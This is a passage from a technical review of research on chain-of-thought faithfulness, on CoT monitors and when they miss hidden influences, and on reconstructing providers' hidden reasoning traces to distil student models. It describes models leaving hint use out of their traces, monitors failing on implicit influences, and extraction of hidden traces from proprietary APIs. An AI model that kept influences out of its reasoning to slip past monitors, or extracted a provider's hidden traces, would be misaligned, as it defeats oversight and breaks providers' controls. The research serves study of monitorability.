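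Later work found early decisions in longer traces too. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer a model would give at each point and found that 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning tokens, averaged over several hard benchmarks, came after the answer last changed. Some of that text is still useful, because a model that checks its result and finds it correct produces the same pattern, even if a failed check would have changed the answer.

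*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared forced early answers with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, both methods could identify the answer almost from the start, well before a monitor reading the trace could. The paper calls such reasoning performative. On harder questions, the probes and the monitor improved at more similar rates.

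A truncation test can mislead if a hint remains in the prompt when the model answers. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) left an answer key in the prompt, and their model answered correctly in 998 of 1,000 cases without any written explanation. These early answers came from the key, so they were not evidence about the explanation.

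If a model keeps its original answer after researchers insert an error into its reasoning trace, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the error.

### Is a silent trace a false one?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that traces often diverge from the model's decision process and that people should not treat them as explanations. The practice is common in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm; in the paper's survey, 16 of 42 papers on medical AI presented traces as a way of interpreting the model. The hint results support this caution. Experimenters can tell when a trace omits a hint because they planted it, but an ordinary reader has no list of possible influences to check the trace against, so a trace that omits one looks complete.

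*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that hint tests count traces as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of parallel operations, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. In experiments with Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, many of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, over half of them for some models. Allowing more tokens raised the rate at which models mentioned the hint to as much as 90 percent in some settings. The paper also found that a hint can influence the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it.

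*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint can influence which consideration a model brings up next at each point in its trace. If the hint is that a professor favours option B, the model may think of more arguments for B, and those arguments then actually lead it to B. A reader would have trouble finding logical gaps in such a trace.

This account fits both sets of results. It also implies that a silent trace is more useful to a student than a pure rationalization, because its steps helped produce the answer. But the trace omits the reason for choosing those steps, so the student sees a one-sided selection of arguments as if the question alone had prompted it.

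### Problems too hard to solve without writing

Another defence of traces is that a model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing. It has no need to write about a hint such as "the answer is B", because the hint takes no effort to use.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, must use its trace as working memory when its reasoning is long enough. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upward through the stack. To use a result from the top layers in further calculation, the model has to write a token, which then enters at the bottom. In a model with 80 layers, a chain of dependent steps cannot be longer than 80 layers unless it passes through the text. Writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit to about 80,000 layers.

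Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think out loud from a propensity to do so, which models may also have on easy tasks but could lose. They add that the need does not guarantee a readable trace. A model could in principle use words with private meanings, though current models tend to use language as people do. The trace may also omit relevant reasoning that the model doesn't need to write out.

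METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. Its researchers chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the models had failed all ten times they tried, then supplied clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. In 21,272 runs where a model could not work out the clue without writing out its reasoning, the researchers found only three in which it plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

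That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR illustrates it with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 in its trace, but claims to have seen the sum in a dream, counts as faithful because it shows the work. The strict definition requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and under it models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. A detector that was given the trace but not the clue identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of genuine solutions. To get these runs, METR had to use an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to rely on clues, and this prompt may also have made them more open about doing so.

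More recent models show a similar difference between easy and hard hints. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) extended an experiment by Emmons and colleagues from Google's Gemini models to 11 models from six families. A simple hint named an option. A complex one might define it as (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on, which gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or option C. With simple hints, models silently chose the hinted option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the decoding. Dhoot cautions that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they could not decode them, in which case their results would not be evidence about their openness.

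Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found an important exception. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses, using cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. They then removed one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled new traces. If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the item and p₀ the rate without it, then

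R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct responses that the item influenced. If removing the patient's sex lowers the rate from 50 to 40 percent, for example, R is 20 percent, and at least that share of the correct traces should use it in their reasoning.

In the experiment, R averaged at least 19 percent for the patient's sex and 24 percent for a record entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never used either as a reason in its traces. When the researchers inserted the missing item after the model had settled on an answer, it had only 7 and 14 percent of its full effect, respectively, so most of the influence had operated during the written reasoning.

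This narrows the argument from difficulty. METR's complex clues needed several steps of their own, which appeared in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly shift many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible once it needs enough consecutive steps of its own, but they have not tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan, 2026) found that, in two of four settings, monitors detected an influence 41 to 46 percentage points less often when it came as a casual aside than when the prompt told the model to act on it and hide it.

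Which tasks are too hard to do without a trace also depends on the model. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured tasks by how long they take humans, and found that the length models can complete without a trace has doubled roughly every year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this length is probably 15 to 40 minutes for that model. A stronger teacher can therefore leave more of its work out of the trace, which is one of several reasons AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) matters for distillation as well as for oversight.

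### What a summary keeps

There seems to be no published count of how often providers' summaries omit admissions found in the native trace. The nearest direct evidence comes from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, whose researchers obtained hidden traces and compared them with the summaries. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. The model may have remembered some of the published answers. A summary that reported only the derivation would make such a trace look like an ordinary solution.

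Young's experiment provides indirect evidence by comparing native traces with the final answers that users see. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 percent of traces and no answers, and for DeepSeek-R1, in 95.5 percent of traces and 72.5 percent of answers. Keyword counts are crude, and a final answer has a different purpose from a summary. But most reconstructions start from answers, and if an answer doesn't mention the hint, a model has no basis for reconstructing the trace's acknowledgment of it.

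The summariser's omissions compound the teacher's. If 70 of 100 native traces mention a hint and the summariser keeps 60 percent of those mentions, only 42 of the summaries used to train the student will mention it. Someone who sees only the summaries cannot tell how many of the 58 omissions came from the teacher and how many from the summariser.

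## Why a trace written with the answer in view teaches something else

A trace can be correct, readable and complete and still be poor training material, because its writer could see the answer and the student won't. The writer of an answer-conditioned trace samples it from P(R | Q, A), where R is the trace, Q the question and A the answer, but the student has to produce one from P(R | Q). Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, treat this as a mismatch between training and use. They expect it to do the most harm on questions unlike the training questions, where familiar patterns no longer help the student.

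Whether the mismatch does harm depends on how the answer changed the trace.

### Selecting routes and inventing them

Suppose that the writer and the student are the same model, and that the writer uses the answer exactly as probability theory prescribes. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)

Here P(R | Q) is the probability that the model writes R unaided, P(A | Q, R) is the probability that R leads it to the right answer, and P(A | Q) is its overall accuracy on the question. Knowing the answer multiplies the probability of each trace by that trace's success rate divided by the average success rate, so traces that succeed more often than average become more common. A trace that the model would never write unaided still has probability zero. A student trained on this distribution therefore learns only from traces it could have written itself, with the more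 successful ones overrepresented.

The ordinary step of STaR keeps only the unaided attempts that end in the right answer, which yields exactly this distribution. However, it takes about 1/P(A | Q) attempts to get one usable trace, or 10,000 attempts for a question that the model solves once in 10,000. With the answer in the prompt, the model can produce a trace that ends correctly on the first attempt.

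But a language model with an answer in its prompt predicts a plausible continuation of the text instead of applying Bayes' rule, and the text after a stated answer is usually a justification of it. Because P(A | Q, R) is at most 1, Bayes' rule can raise a trace's probability by a factor of at most 1/P(A | Q), which is about 2.6 for a question that the model solves 38 percent of the time. A larger increase is a sign that the model is not following the rule. In the jacket problem, seeing the answer probably raises the probability of the opening "The price must have been 100" by more than that limit, since a solver who can't see the answer would almost never begin that way.

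### A worked example

A hypothetical student model answers four-option multiple-choice questions. It derives the answer 20 percent of the time, and is right in 90 percent of those cases. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 25 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38.

Now let it train on its own routes, sampled in proportion to their probability given the right answer:

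| Route | Share before | Success rate | Share among training traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derive | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.38 = 0.47 |
| Guess | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.38 = 0.53 |

If the student copies these proportions, its accuracy rises to 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.25, or about 0.56. More than half of its training traces are still lucky guesses, but deriving has more than doubled its share. A second round of the same procedure brings the accuracy to about 0.75. In general, if s is the success rate of a route, the new accuracy is

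E[s²] / E[s] = E[s] + Var(s) / E[s]

where E is the average over the student's routes and Var is the variance. The second term is never negative, so this kind of selection cannot lower accuracy. It helps most when some routes work much better than others, and does nothing when all work equally well.

Suppose instead that another model, which knows the answers, writes a justification for each training question. Every trace names the correct option and then gives reasons for it, so a filter that checks final answers would accept them all. On a new question, the student imitates the traces by naming an option and then defending it. It has no basis for choosing the option, so its accuracy falls from 0.38 to 0.25, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

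If a share m of the traces in a mixed dataset are justifications and the rest are routes selected as in the table, the student's accuracy is about 0.56 − 0.31m. When justifications make up more than about 58 percent of the data, the student ends up less accurate than it was before training.

The example assumes that the student copies the proportions in its data exactly, that it derives answers as well after training as before, and that its choice of route does not depend on the question. It also assumes that a student writing a justification picks an option before using any of its knowledge. This last assumption causes the fall to 0.25, and it is too strong for real students, because their first guess is often better than chance and they can learn facts from the justifications.

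### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues use three scores to measure anchoring in real answer-conditioned traces. Anchoring is the influence of a visible answer on the trace written to support it.

Lexical anchoring is the overlap in words. It starts from the content words of the answer that do not already occur in the question, and asks how many of them recur in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) × min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) × n_A(w)

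Both sums run over those words. n_R(w) and n_A(w) count how often the word w occurs in the trace and the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the answer makes it to predict the trace, token by token:

A_traj = (1/T) Σₜ [H(Q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − H(Q, A, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)]

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and H is the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's next-token distribution given the text in brackets. If eight next tokens are equally likely without the answer, H is 3 bits. If including the answer narrows these to two equally likely tokens, H is 1 bit, and the difference at that point is 2 bits. To save computation, the experiments estimate the average from five points in each trace.

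Probabilistic anchoring goes in the other direction and measures how much the trace gives away about the answer:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, and the score is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If each answer token takes 2 bits to predict from the question alone and 1.5 bits from the question and trace together, the score is 0.25.

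A high value of the third score is not necessarily a fault, because a good derivation also makes its conclusion predictable. The score is more informative for long replies, which contain many details that no reasoning about the question would determine. Peng and colleagues used replies of this kind. Their questions came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Qwen3-Max, a large model, wrote and repeatedly refined the reference replies.

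### Telling the writer to conceal the answer

An obvious remedy is to show the writer the answer and forbid it to give anything away. Peng and colleagues tried two such instructions. One repeated three times that the explanation must not reveal or hint at the solution. The other added that the writer would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. They compared both with a neutral instruction and with their own method, which makes the writer plan a skeleton first. The writer was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507:

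| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Conceal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Conceal it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The scores are rescaled so that zero corresponds to traces written without the answer and 50 to the median of the four methods. Concealment lowered word overlap slightly but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5, so the answer had more influence on what came next even though less of its wording appeared. Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. On their account, a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

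The evidence for that account is thin. On the original scale, the score rises from 31.5 to 34.7, while traces written without the answer score 2.3. With Qwen3-8B, the rescaled score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. Two other concealment prompts, reported in an appendix, scored slightly below the neutral one. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, and the rise mostly disappeared when the team recalibrated that measure. Two language models also judged how much 500 traces depended on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rated concealed traces marginally more dependent than neutral ones, but GPT-5.4 rated them less dependent. Nobody has yet looked inside a model for the supposed monitoring. The results do support the claim that these instructions remove some of the answer's words but leave most of its influence in place.

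### Planning a skeleton first

The alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, gives the writer something to follow other than the answer. The writer first produces a skeleton S, a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect, branch) and a short description of what to do that leaves out the result. A step may say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the skeleton into a full trace. For the jacket problem, the skeleton might have four steps: settle which price the 20 percent refers to (plan), compare adding the discount back with dividing by the remaining share (branch), carry out the better method (infer), and apply the discount to the result (evaluate).

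The writer still sees the answer at both stages. Peng and colleagues can bound the information that passes through the skeleton, but not what the writer takes directly from the answer when it expands it:

I(A; R | Q) ≤ I(A; S | Q) + I(A; R | Q, S)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one text reveals about another. With eight tags, each step can carry up to 3 bits in its tag, plus whatever its description leaks. The tags of a ten-step skeleton can therefore carry 30 bits. That is little compared with the information in a long chat reply, but a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking a short answer. The case for skeletons rests on experimental evidence, which is stronger here than the evidence against concealment. All three anchoring scores fell, and a separate check found that 98.9 percent of the traces still led toward the same kind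 of reply as the reference.

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter model to write skeletons and traces in this format, then trained students on its output. Both judges rated this model's traces the most self-contained and the least dependent on the answer.

### The fall on AIME

For the training experiments, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote traces for 100,000 LMArena questions and their reference answers. Students trained on these traces then took two tests far from the training data: AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

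| Traces used in training | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 70.0 | 58.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Neutral | 33.3 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Conceal the answer | 35.0 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Conceal it, with a threat | 33.3 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Skeleton, by prompting | 40.0 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| Skeleton, by a fine-tuned writer | 44.2 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 65.2 |

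The smaller student's accuracy on AIME fell from 70.0 to 33.3, and the best skeleton traces recovered about 30 percent of the loss. Peng and colleagues read this as a sign that answer-conditioned traces teach harmful habits, namely reasoning linearly and confidently, without exploring.

However, the training questions were general chat. Qwen3-8B was already a capable reasoning model, and training on 100,000 examples about other things might have weakened its mathematical reasoning whether or not the writer had seen the answers. Peng and colleagues point to the lack of contest-level mathematics in the data. The length of the traces is another possible cause. The traces in their anchoring measurements were only about 350 tokens long, and if the training traces were similar, students learned from short reasoning and were then tested on problems where longer reasoning helps.

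Separating these causes requires students trained on the same questions with traces written without the answer. Peng and colleagues trained such students on 16,000 questions but report only their scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended user requests. Students trained on the teacher's ordinary reasoning scored 45.2, and those trained on neutral answer-conditioned traces scored 44.0. When the experiment was repeated with a Kimi model as teacher and evaluator, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. These results suggest that letting the teacher see the answer lowered students' scores on chat questions by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The effect on AIME is unknown, so the fall from 70.0 to 33.3 cannot be attributed to answer visibility alone.

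Comparing neutral and skeleton traces is cleaner because the questions and answers are the same. Prompting for a skeleton raised the 8B student's AIME score by 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, but did not improve the 32B student's score. Traces from the fine-tuned writer helped both students more, but that writer had also learned from examples based on Qwen3-Max's reasoning, so some of its advantage may come from better reasoning rather than less anchoring. The training formulas, as printed, also give the student the answer as an input, which it does not have at test time.

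### The same comparison in mathematics

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, ran a comparison closer to the missing one, with mathematics in both training and testing. They took 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and a half of the time, and had this model solve them with different kinds of help. They then counted ten words that express doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check":

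| What the model saw besides the problem | Score | Average tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a correct solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response generated with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning trace | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

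With the full solution in view, the model wrote about a seventh as much and expressed doubt a third as often per token.

They then fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 correct unaided responses and on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 percent to 51.0 percent after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2 percent after training on the others. On MATH500, a broader set of problems, it fell from 92.2 percent to 90.9 and 65.5 percent respectively. Both runs used the same model, subject and number of examples, and every response was correct. Compared with the AIME result from chat data, this is much stronger evidence that showing the writer a solution can make a trace worse for training.

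This comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the answer. The spoiled traces were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens against 12,000, and their writer had seen a complete solution with its reasoning, which a provider hides. Someone reconstructing a hidden trace usually has only the teacher's visible answer. That is closer to the second row of the table, where the writer's style hardly changed. Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune a student on those traces, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have done any damage.

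Two further experiments tested whether the missing doubt matters or is only a by-product. In one, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, without showing the model any solution. Its responses became shorter and its performance dropped, though less than when a copy of the model that could see the solution supplied the training signal. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), a companion paper by largely the same team, describes the other experiment, in which models were told to solve problems without expressing doubt and were then trained on 800 of their own correct traces. The score of a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50.0 to 30.0 percent.

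No one had shown those models an answer. So an instruction, like a visible solution, can produce confident traces that make a strong reasoner worse. A developer who removes both the mentions of the answer and all the false starts from a trace may lose the benefit.

### Self-distillation with privileged information

Another line of research compares a model that can see the answer with one that can't at every single token. In on-policy self-distillation, nobody writes a substitute trace. The student writes its own attempt at a problem. A second copy of the same model, the teacher, also sees a reference solution, which researchers call privileged information. It reads the attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student towards them. In the standard form, the loss at position t is

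KL( p(· | Q, S, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | Q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where S is the reference solution, y is the student's attempt, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. Teacher and student begin with identical parameters, so any initial difference between them comes from the solution in the prompt.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this work on mathematical reasoning. It describes the training signal for a token as the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability for the teacher, which sees the solution, to its probability for the student, which doesn't. Tokens that the solution makes more likely get a positive signal. Words of deliberation such as "wait" tend to get a negative one, because a teacher that has the solution has little use for them. If "wait" has a probability of 10 percent for the student and 2 percent for the teacher, the signal is log(0.02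 / 0.10) = −1.6, and the student learns to write "wait" less. But the student still has to search for the answer, and "wait" often begins a new approach.

The damage depends on the model. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues found privileged information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17 percent in relative terms, but helped models tuned to follow instructions. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, training the 7B model with a teacher that had the full solution cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0.

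The range of problems also matters. With 128 or fewer training problems, the same method quickly reached high training scores, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, shortening began to lower the training score relative to reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues think this explains earlier successes in chemistry, where the data covered only six types of problem. A student that will see only familiar types can leave out many expressions of uncertainty. But small training sets gave the worst results on unfamiliar problems.

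Robotics researchers ran into this problem earlier. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which a driving agent learned from a teacher that had the exact road layout. The training worked because the student could recover that layout from its camera. When a student cannot recover the teacher's information, it learns an average over the possibilities, which can be a poor policy. The condition from Bayes' rule applies here too, since a student can use only routes it could find from its own inputs.

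*PAST* (2026) proves that training on a perfect teacher's predictions may not improve the student in this setting. The task is to write a string of T bits that are all equal. The student flips a fair coin for each bit, so with ten bits it succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt in advance and predicts that bit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string, it would always succeed. But the student's earlier bits don't indicate what the last bit will be, so the teacher's predictions average out to a fair coin, and training changes nothing. The proof depends on the teacher making its predictions on the student's text. A student trained on the teacher's own strings would see ten equal bits each time and could learn to repeat its first bit.

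### Swapping the answer

In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher corrects a wrong answer in its prompt or argues for it. They took a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that received the reference answer to each multiple-choice question, replaced that answer with a randomly chosen wrong option, and let the model write a full trace.

The model ended on the inserted wrong option in 59.1 percent of 44 science questions and 62.5 percent of 40 biology questions. Ordinary mistakes would have produced that option about 13 to 14 percent of the time. The samples are small, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but the gap is about three times that. In one type of trace, the model explained why the inserted option was correct and how this ruled out the other three.

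A model that argues for whatever option it receives will also give a tidy argument for a correct one, which hides the behaviour when the reference is right. There is therefore little reason to think that the model's correct traces are derivations. However, the test used only one small model, and a stronger one might notice more of the errors. The test also did not include mathematics, where the researchers expect the problem to be worst.

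They also state that the student inherits the habit, but they did not run the test on a student. Their student hardly changed under the answer-seeing teacher. Its average over four tasks went from 21.2 to 22.6 percent.

The researchers instead propose a teacher that is not given the answer. It has the same parameters as the student plus a short learned prefix. Without an answer in its input, it necessarily followed the inserted option no more often than chance. But two of the four datasets used to train the prefix lacked reasoning, so the researchers had a 235-billion-parameter model write some, given the verified answer. On one of these, a biology dataset, accuracy on 50 questions rose from 32 percent for the base model to 62 percent for the student. Answer-conditioned traces from a much stronger model evidently did not prevent a large gain there.

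### How much of the effect comes from knowing the answer

The newest evidence suggests that part of the loss of doubt has little to do with the answer. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) first confirmed the basic effect. When a 1.7B student was trained directly towards a teacher that saw the solution, the student's responses shrank from about 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 percent.

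He and colleagues then gave the teacher a solution to a different problem, which contained no information about the right answer. It discouraged almost the same words as the relevant solution had. Of the 24 kinds of word most often affected, 23 were the same in both conditions, including "maybe", "however", "wait" and "check". The shifts were smaller, averaging 0.27 compared with 0.44 for the relevant solution. So a finished solution in the prompt makes a model write in the style of a finished solution even when the content is useless, and a relevant solution strengthens the effect. A writer of substitute traces may pick up the same style from the polished reply in its prompt, though they did not test that.

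The full solution reduced the typical probability of "wait" by about 65 percent, while the answer alone reduced it by 23 to 29 percent. The answer alone mainly affected when the teacher ended the response. The teacher became more likely to end it if the student's answer matched the one in the teacher's prompt, and less likely if it didn't.

These findings also help explain why some early papers reported gains from self-distillation. The original method limits how much any one token can add to the loss, and He and colleagues show that this limit can reverse the direction of training. For example, the student might give "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4 at a position where the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Without the limit, training moves the student's probability for "wait" towards 0.1. With the limit, the large term for "so" no longer affects training, and the effective target for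 "wait" becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the student's output becomes more hesitant even though the teacher's is less hesitant than the student's.

He and colleagues then deliberately pushed students away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 27.1 to 73.8 percent, and irrelevant solutions worked nearly as well. All of these students were Qwen models with thinking mode switched off, so the training may mostly have restored behavior they already had. Robert and Qader warn that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models.

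One of their experiments isolates the effect of showing the solution to a teacher stronger than the student, the usual arrangement in distillation. A 4B teacher trained a 1.7B student twice, and the two runs differed only in whether the teacher's prompt included the solution. The student's average over seven benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 53.6 percent without the solution and to 51.2 percent with it. Six of the seven scores were lower with the solution. The difference of 2.4 points is small compared with the student's gain, and far smaller than the losses Kim and colleagues found when they trained an already strong reasoner on traces written from full solutions.

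The kind of help the teacher receives matters as well as the amount. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Yu and colleagues that varied the information a strong teacher received about each problem. On C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher received nothing extra, 59.5 when it received the final answer, and 71.3 when it received step-by-step hints without the calculations. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports that the same reference can help or hurt depending on which of the student's attempts the training uses. The value of a worked solution therefore has to be measured on the student that will learn from it.

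## What students gain in accuracy

Students trained on reconstructed traces usually score higher than students trained only on the teacher's answers and any summaries it shows. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the teacher, because a different model wrote the reasoning and the student may have learned mainly from that model.

### Reconstructions for GPT-5.4 mini

Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, at a cost of about 173 dollars, and had their inversion models write a long trace for each. They fine-tuned two students on the results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither of which is a reasoning model. The tests included MATH500, with its 500 competition problems, and JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

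| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Reconstructed traces, writer trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Reconstructed traces, writer trained on a 1.5B distilled R1 | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
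| DeepSeek-R1's own traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| The 1.5B model's own traces and answers | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |

Qwen was already good at MATH500, so poor training data could lower its score a lot. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had optimised it for that test. Adding GPT-5.4 mini's summaries to the answers cut its score from 68.4 to 19.8. Adding summaries did no harm when R1 was used as the hidden teacher and another model wrote imitation summaries of its traces. The score was 61.0 with answers alone and 63.0 with summaries. So the damage depends on what the summaries and answers contain, and GPT-5.4 mini often names steps in its summaries without working through them.

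Those same summaries were useful as input to the model that wrote the traces. When that model was given the summaries along with the questions and answers, Qwen trained on its traces scored 76.0 percent on MATH500 and 43.7 percent on JEEBench, compared with 71.8 and 41.6 percent when the model was given only the questions and answers.

Reconstruction did not improve coding. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen scored 28.9 percent both before and after training on the reconstructed traces, and Llama's score fell from 13.1 to 10.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues blame a mathematical style of reasoning that doesn't suit programming, along with differences in output format. Removing the traces from programming questions and keeping only the answers raised Llama's score on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, from 20.7 to 51.2 percent.

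### What the hidden teacher adds

DeepSeek-R1 is an open model, so a developer could skip GPT-5.4 mini and train the student directly on R1's traces. Qwen trained this way scored 72.2 percent on MATH500 and 43.7 percent on JEEBench, compared with 76.0 and 43.7 percent when trained on the reconstructions. The MATH500 gap is 19 problems out of 500, which could be chance, and Llama scored higher on both tests when trained on R1's traces. Much of the gain over the untrained students may therefore come from R1's way of reasoning, which the model that wrote the reconstructions had learned to imitate, rather than from GPT-5.4 mini.

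R1 is also about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, so the student had little more to gain from the hidden teacher. R1 scores 91.6 percent on MATH500 and 87.1 percent on JEEBench, compared with 91.4 and 85.1 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the hidden teacher is much stronger than any model whose traces are available.

The experiment with the 1.5B distilled R1 comes closer to that situation, since this model solves only 32.6 percent of JEEBench. Training Qwen directly on this model's traces made Qwen worse. When the traces were used to train the writer, which then worked from GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, Qwen scored 10.0 points higher on MATH500 and 11.9 points higher on JEEBench than it did after training on the traces directly. This is better evidence that something useful came from the hidden teacher, but the new traces also came from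 a larger model, the fine-tuned 7B writer, and far more of their answers were presumably correct. Testing whether GPT-5.4 mini in particular mattered would require giving the same writer correct answers from another source. The practical benefit was also small, because Qwen ended only 2.0 and 3.3 points above its scores before any training.

With the writer trained on R1, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose with more data, from 67.0 percent after 5,000 questions to 77.6 after 10,000 and 80.8 after 15,000. (The 10,000-question score differs from the 76.0 in the table, which gives some idea of how much such scores vary.) After 5,000 questions, the student still did worse than the untrained model. There is no matching curve for R1's own traces, so it is unclear whether the reconstructions would keep a lead as the data grew.

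### Reconstructed, prompted and native traces from the same teachers

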